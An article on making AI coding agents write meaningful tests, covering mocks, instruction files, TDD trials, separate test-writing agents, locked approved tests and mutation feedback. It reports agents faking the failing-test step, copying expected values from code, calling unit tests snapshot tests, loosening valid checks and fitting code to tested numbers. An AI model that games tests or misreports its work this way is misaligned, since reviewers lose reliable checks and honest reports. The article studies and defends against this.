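PANTA used mocks in only 7 of the 130 classes, so they can't explain most of its 14-point deficit. IntTestGen also worked for more rounds (17 against 7 on average) and used almost five times as many tokens per method. Without examples of how the project builds its objects, IntTestGen's mutation score fell to 40.4%, close to PANTA's. Removing any one of its other three main components lowered the score to between 39.6% and 43.1%. The result is better evidence for showing a model how to use real objects, and for checking its repairs, than for banning mocks.

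On 30 classes from five newer projects, IntTestGen again had much higher line coverage than PANTA (76.0% against 53.3%), but their mutation scores were almost identical (47.1% and 46.9%). PANTA wrote more tests, which gave it more chances to kill mutants. Xu and colleagues also say that precise assertions about complicated behaviour remain hard to write. In the project where PANTA used mocks most, it killed 59% of the mutants and IntTestGen killed 43%.

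Real dependencies can also make a suite slow and flaky, with tests that sometimes fail even though the code is correct. If 50 tests each fail by accident one time in a hundred, about 40% of runs will contain at least one false failure. These failures are a bigger problem for an agent than for a person, because the agent may respond by changing correct code or loosening a valid check.

The objection applies mainly to networks, clocks and shared databases. IntTestGen uses only classes from the same project, not outside services. An in-memory ledger is about as fast as a mock. A team can run tests with fakes and ordinary classes after every edit, run the database tests before merging, and run tests against the payment provider's test service once a night. A person should confirm that a nightly failure is genuine before passing it to the agent.

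### Write the rules down, but don't rely on them

Many agents read an instruction file at the start of a session. Claude Code, for example, reads one called `CLAUDE.md`. Hora and Robbes searched GitHub for such files in October 2025 and counted how many mention tests and mocks:

| File | Number found | Mention tests | Mention mocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `CLAUDE.md` | 112,000 | 102,000 | 13,000 |
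| `copilot-instructions.md` | 44,000 | 27,000 | 7,000 |
| `CURSOR.md` | 4,800 | 1,300 | 200 |

About 91% of the `CLAUDE.md` files mention tests, but only 12% mention mocks. Some of those mentions encourage mocking. For example, the file for Apache Superset, a data-analysis tool, includes an instruction to use `MagicMock` for configuration objects.

The browser-use project, which lets AI agents operate a web browser, has one of the strictest rules. Its `CLAUDE.md` forbids mocks in tests, except for mocks of the language model. Agents made five commits that added mocks. Three mocked the language model, as the rule allows, and the other two apparently broke the rule. Hora and Robbes don't report how many tests agents wrote in that project or how often they used mocks before the rule existed, so there might have been only five such commits even without the rule.

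Hora and Robbes recommend putting guidance on mocks in these files, and leave it to future research to find out whether agents follow it. For the refund code, the guidance could look like this:

```
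## Tests
- Use the real Order class, and the fakes in tests/fakes.py for the
  ledger and the gateway. Don't write new fakes.
- Use a mock only for an error that the fakes can't produce. Build it
  with create_autospec and name the error in a comment.
- Never patch or copy the function that the test checks.
- Take expected values from docs/refunds.md, not from the code's output.
- Show that each new test fails on a broken version of the code.
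- If a test disagrees with the code and docs/refunds.md supports the
  test, leave it failing and report it.
```

Automatic checks can enforce part of this. A text search will find most patches of `refund` and any new `Mock()` that doesn't use autospec. It can't show where an expected value came from. The agent could run the code, see 50, and write a comment that justifies 50. It could also claim that a test failed on broken code without running the test, so a reviewer should ask for the log or repeat the run.

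### Decide the expected results before the code exists

Models copy expected values from code they can see, and in the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues they caught far fewer faults as a result. The remedy is to write down examples before there is any code to copy. For refunds, a short table in `docs/refunds.md` is enough:

| Paid | Already refunded | Requested | Sent to the card | Left |
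| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 30 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| 100 | 30 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 100 | 30 | 71 | nothing (refused) | 70 |
| 100 | 30 | −10 | ? | ? |

The last row is the most useful because whoever fills in the table has to decide how to handle negative refunds, probably by refusing them. An agent that writes its tests after the code could easily take the 80 that `refund` currently returns and record it as the right answer.

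The agent can then turn each row into a test, and a reviewer can check the numbers against the table instead of recalculating them. But the table covers only the cases somebody thought of, and somebody has to know the right answers. Nobody will calculate the output of a file decompressor by hand, for instance, so the examples have to come from a published specification or a trusted existing program.

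### Make every test fail once

A test that has failed an assertion on faulty code is not tautological. Test-driven development (TDD) makes seeing a test fail part of the process. The developer writes a test, runs it and sees it fail ("red"), writes just enough code to make it pass ("green"), then tidies up. Willison (2026) recommends telling an agent to "Use red/green TDD" as a short way to get better results.

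The agent should start with a stub of `refund` that only returns `None`, because if the function doesn't exist, even an empty test fails. A mirror test that expects 50 fails on the stub, as a good test would, then passes once the agent writes code with the matching bug. So seeing a test fail first doesn't show that its expected value is right.

Agents also don't follow the procedure reliably. *TDD inside the agent loop*, by a technologist at the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes a small trial in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote small business programs from scratch, some with TDD and some without. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the programs without knowing which were which, and usually ranked those written without TDD higher. On the medium-sized task, the tests written without TDD killed 84.2% and 89.6% of mutants, while the first two sets written with it killed 81.0% and 77.3%. Two more TDD runs with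 a better prompt reached 90.2% and 81.1%.

These runs show that writing the test first doesn't prevent the mistakes it is supposed to prevent, but there are too few of them to show that TDD makes tests worse. Agents sometimes skipped or faked the step where the test should fail, or wrote code for later tests early, so those tests passed immediately. In one TDD run, the program added a headcount to a total in dollars, and a test confirmed the wrong total. Other tests ran the program a second time to produce the "expected" answer. The TDD runs also used about 3 to 8.5 times as many tokens, but that includes text the model had already processed, which costs little to reread.

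In *Improving AI-generated tests using mutation testing*, Senko reports still using red/green TDD where feasible, but has learned to watch for models that ignore instructions to follow it. A script can more dependably run each new test on the old code, or on a version with an empty function body, and save the error message. A reviewer can then see whether an assertion failed or the test merely crashed.

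### Naming a technique is not enough

*How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* (Luu, 2026) tested instructions like these on a much larger scale. The task, taken from Luu's earlier comparison of programming languages, was to write a complete decoder for Zstd, a compressed data format, from its public specification. Agents had no access to the internet or to the tests used to grade the decoder. In the new comparison, all the agents worked in Rust, using OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol.

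There were 26 prompt conditions. One gave no advice on testing, and most of the others named a technique or a tool, as in "Use test-driven development". Luu also tried four skills, which are packages of instructions that an agent can open when they seem relevant. Each of these 30 variants had 160 runs, half at medium effort and half at a very high setting. The score was the share of runs in which the decoder passed every hidden test. The table gives the places of six variants in Luu's ranking:

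| Instruction | Place out of 30 | What the agents did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use property-based testing | 2 | All chose the library Proptest and wrote mostly weak tests, but found some bugs |
| Make no mistakes | 6 | Behaved as they did without advice |
| No advice on testing | 9 | Wrote ordinary unit tests |
| Use mutation testing | 17 | Wrote ordinary tests and rarely did real mutation testing |
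| Use test-driven development | 24 | Wrote twice as many tests, many of them trivial |
| Use QuickCheck | 25 | Checked simple properties, in 63 runs only one |

Property-based testing generates many inputs and checks a rule that should hold for all of them. For `refund`, the rule might be that the total refunded never exceeds the amount paid. QuickCheck and Proptest are both libraries for this technique, but one ranked near the bottom and the other near the top. The joke instruction "Make no mistakes" also beat most of the serious ones. These results support Luu's warning against drawing strong conclusions from the order.

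The TDD instruction changed how agents worked. With it, 67 of 160 runs had a failing test before the agent had written much code, compared with none of the runs without advice. But the agents' tests often used inputs too simple to reveal a mistake. For example, Zstd can split data into four streams, and agents tested this with four identical streams, which can't show whether the code mixes them up. TDD also did poorly in a second comparison, on the email protocol IMAP, with 40 runs per condition.

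Hardly any agents did mutation testing, so the result is weak evidence of how well it works. The evidence on fuzzing, which feeds a program random inputs, is limited for a similar reason. Most agents sent random bytes that the decoder rejected at once. Only 10 of 160 runs generated random inputs with a valid structure, and about half of those runs found real bugs.

A skill that Luu wrote in a couple of minutes came first. It asks the agent to list likely mistakes before writing code and to choose test inputs that would give a different result if the code contained those mistakes. It didn't always work. One agent correctly identified bit order as a risk but then tested it with a palindrome, which reads the same in both directions. Testing `refund` on an order with no earlier refunds hides a bug in the same way.

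The comparison has little direct bearing on mocks. A decoder takes in bytes and returns bytes, so there is no database or payment service to replace, and the score measures the program, not its tests. Luu quotes the programmer Gary Bernhardt's complaint that agents build their testing around excessive mocking, but the experiment didn't test that. With mocks too, though, naming a technique probably doesn't guarantee that the agent will use it well, or even read about it. In the experiment, only 108 of the 160 runs with a skill from the security firm Trail of Bits opened it.

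### Let someone else write the tests

An agent can't copy expected values from code it has never seen. A person who writes the tests from the requirement is the most independent choice, and a second agent is cheaper. Telling the second agent not to look at the code isn't enough, because it can open any file in its workspace. It should work in a separate copy of the project that contains the requirement, the shared fakes and the function's outline, but no code:

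```python
class RefundTooLarge(Exception): ...

def refund(order_id: str, amount: int,
           gateway: Gateway, ledger: Ledger) -> int: ...
```

Somebody then runs the new tests on the real code. When one fails, neither agent should decide alone whether the test or the code is wrong, because each can make the failure disappear by editing its own file. Some failures will come from mistakes in the tests, since agents that work from a specification often write checks that are too strict.

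A second agent on the same model may misread the requirement in the same way as the first, even if it can't see the code. Using a different model helps only in part, because programs from different models also tend to fail on the same inputs. The table of examples helps more, because a row like "71, refused" is hard to misread. The table also shows where the requirement is unclear, and a person's time is best spent on those rows.

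Luu's comparison has the only results on using separate agents. One condition asked agents to audit their code after writing it. In 42 of the 160 runs, the agent gave the audit to an independent agent, and those runs scored worse than the others. Luu notes that agents may have asked for help when they were already struggling. The auditors also read the code, so the comparison doesn't cover tests written by an agent that hasn't seen it.

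In another condition, agents were asked to use differential testing, which runs the same input through two implementations and compares the results. No agent wrote two complete decoders. When agents wrote a part twice, they generally repeated the same bug, presumably because they could see the first version. Em Chu, a developer who commented on the post, forbids separate agents during audits because, in Chu's experience, the model reasons worse with them, though Chu hasn't measured this either.

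### Lock the tests that somebody has approved

An agent that can edit a failing test can change the expected 20 to 50. Once a person has approved the tests, the team can keep them in a directory of their own and have the build server reject any change to them:

```
git diff --exit-code approved -- tests/spec tests/fakes.py conftest.py tests/conftest.py
```

Here `approved` is a tag that only a person can move, and the command reports failure if any listed file differs from the tagged version. The list has to include `conftest.py` and any fakes as well as the tests. Pytest loads `conftest.py` automatically, and a fixture in that file could patch `refund` for every test. A weakened fake would do similar damage.

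Evidence that locking helps is mostly anecdotal. Jamie Brandon, a developer who spoke to Luu, had trouble getting agents to write snapshot tests, which compare a program's output with a saved copy. The agents wrote ordinary unit tests and reported them as snapshot tests. On another project, he got reasonable tests only after he moved them into a separate Rust package and told agents to keep them there and not change the program's public interface. The compiler enforced part of this, because a separate package can't call the program's private functions.

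*TDD inside the agent loop* describes a similar idea, Approved Scenarios, which Ivett Ördög promotes. A person checks each scenario in a purpose-built test runner and freezes its expected result. If the program later gives a different result, the person has to approve it again.

A locked test can be wrong, and the agent can't fix it, so it needs a way to object, such as a note in the pull request that quotes the requirement. In the Zipkin example from MockBench, the agent's first assertion rejected correct code and needed changing. An agent can also pass a locked test by writing code that handles only the tested numbers. A few hidden tests with different numbers will catch that.

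### Return the surviving mutants to the agent

An agent that sees only passes and failures doesn't know what its tests overlook. A list of surviving mutants supplies that information. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model*, built a tool called MutGen that puts the list into the prompt, with the line, the change and whether any test reached it. They tried it on 204 short Java methods with Llama 3.3, a model from 2024, so the scores themselves are already history. The comparison between methods is still of interest:

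| Average mutation score | HumanEval-Java (104 methods) | LeetCode-Java (100 methods) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EvoSuite | 69.5% | 58.9% |
| Llama 3.3 without the list | 77.9% | 69.9% |
| MutGen | 89.5% | 89.1% |

Line and branch coverage were above 92% for all three, so measuring coverage alone would have missed most of the difference. After four rounds, MutGen had killed 93.3% and 94.7% of the mutants in the two sets. The list was only partly responsible for this result. When the researchers removed one component at a time, the largest drop came from removing a step that replaces the code's comments with a short summary.

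Meta built a similar system earlier for privacy-critical code in apps such as WhatsApp and Instagram. Wang and colleagues write that a language model creates the mutants and the system generates new tests from existing ones. Senko also likes mutants written by a model, because they resemble real mistakes more closely than a tool's mechanical edits do. The drawback is that some may be equivalent mutants.

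MutGen's method of repairing failing tests is unsuitable for new code. When a generated test fails because its expected value differs from the code's output, the repair prompt instructs the model to replace the expected value with the output. If an `assertTrue` fails, the model changes it to `assertFalse`. This rule would turn a correct test of the `refund` that ignores earlier refunds into a mirror test. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the code is correct. The repair step rescued about half of nearly 4,000 failing tests.

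The methods in this experiment also had no outside dependencies, so there was nothing to mock. The mutants closest to a missing `ledger.record` call were those that delete a call to a method that returns nothing. MutGen killed only 18 of the 26 such mutants in HumanEval-Java, one of its lowest rates.

Since agents seldom carry out mutation testing when asked, the team should run the tool itself and pass on the survivors. The message has to send the agent to the requirement for the answer:

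> In `refund`, changing `amount > left` to `amount >= left` doesn't make any test fail. Check `docs/refunds.md` for what should happen to a refund of exactly 70, and write a test for it. If the test fails on the current code, leave it failing and report it. If no input can distinguish the two versions, explain why and don't add a test.

Suppose the code already has `>=` by mistake and no test checks the value 70. The tool changes `>=` to `>`, that mutant survives, and the agent receives the same message with the two signs swapped. An agent that follows the message writes a test that fails and reveals the bug. MutGen's rule would have changed that test to expect a refusal.

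### A checklist for accepting a pull request

Some teams accept a change if it comes with a test file. Banik and colleagues point out that this rule leads teams to overestimate how much has been verified, because a test file may contain no assertions. These questions are a better way to decide whether to accept a change. The first three take a few minutes and suit any change, while the rest are worth the time for code that handles money, stored data or security.

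1. Does each new test fail on the old code or on an emptied function, and does an assertion cause the failure?
2. Does every test run the real code, without patching it or testing a copy?
3. Has the agent removed an assertion, changed an expected value or skipped a test? If so, which line of the requirement justifies it?
4. Can the reviewer trace each expected value to the requirement, and do the inputs separate the right answer from the likely mistakes?
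5. Does each mock have a reason, and would a shared fake or the real object do instead?
6. Where a call matters, does the test check its arguments and how often it happens? For asynchronous code, does it also check that the program waited for the call to finish? In one Python task, Ning and colleagues found a generated test that checked the arguments and the number of calls but left out this last check.
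7. For each surviving mutant in the changed lines, is there a new test or a convincing explanation of why none is needed?
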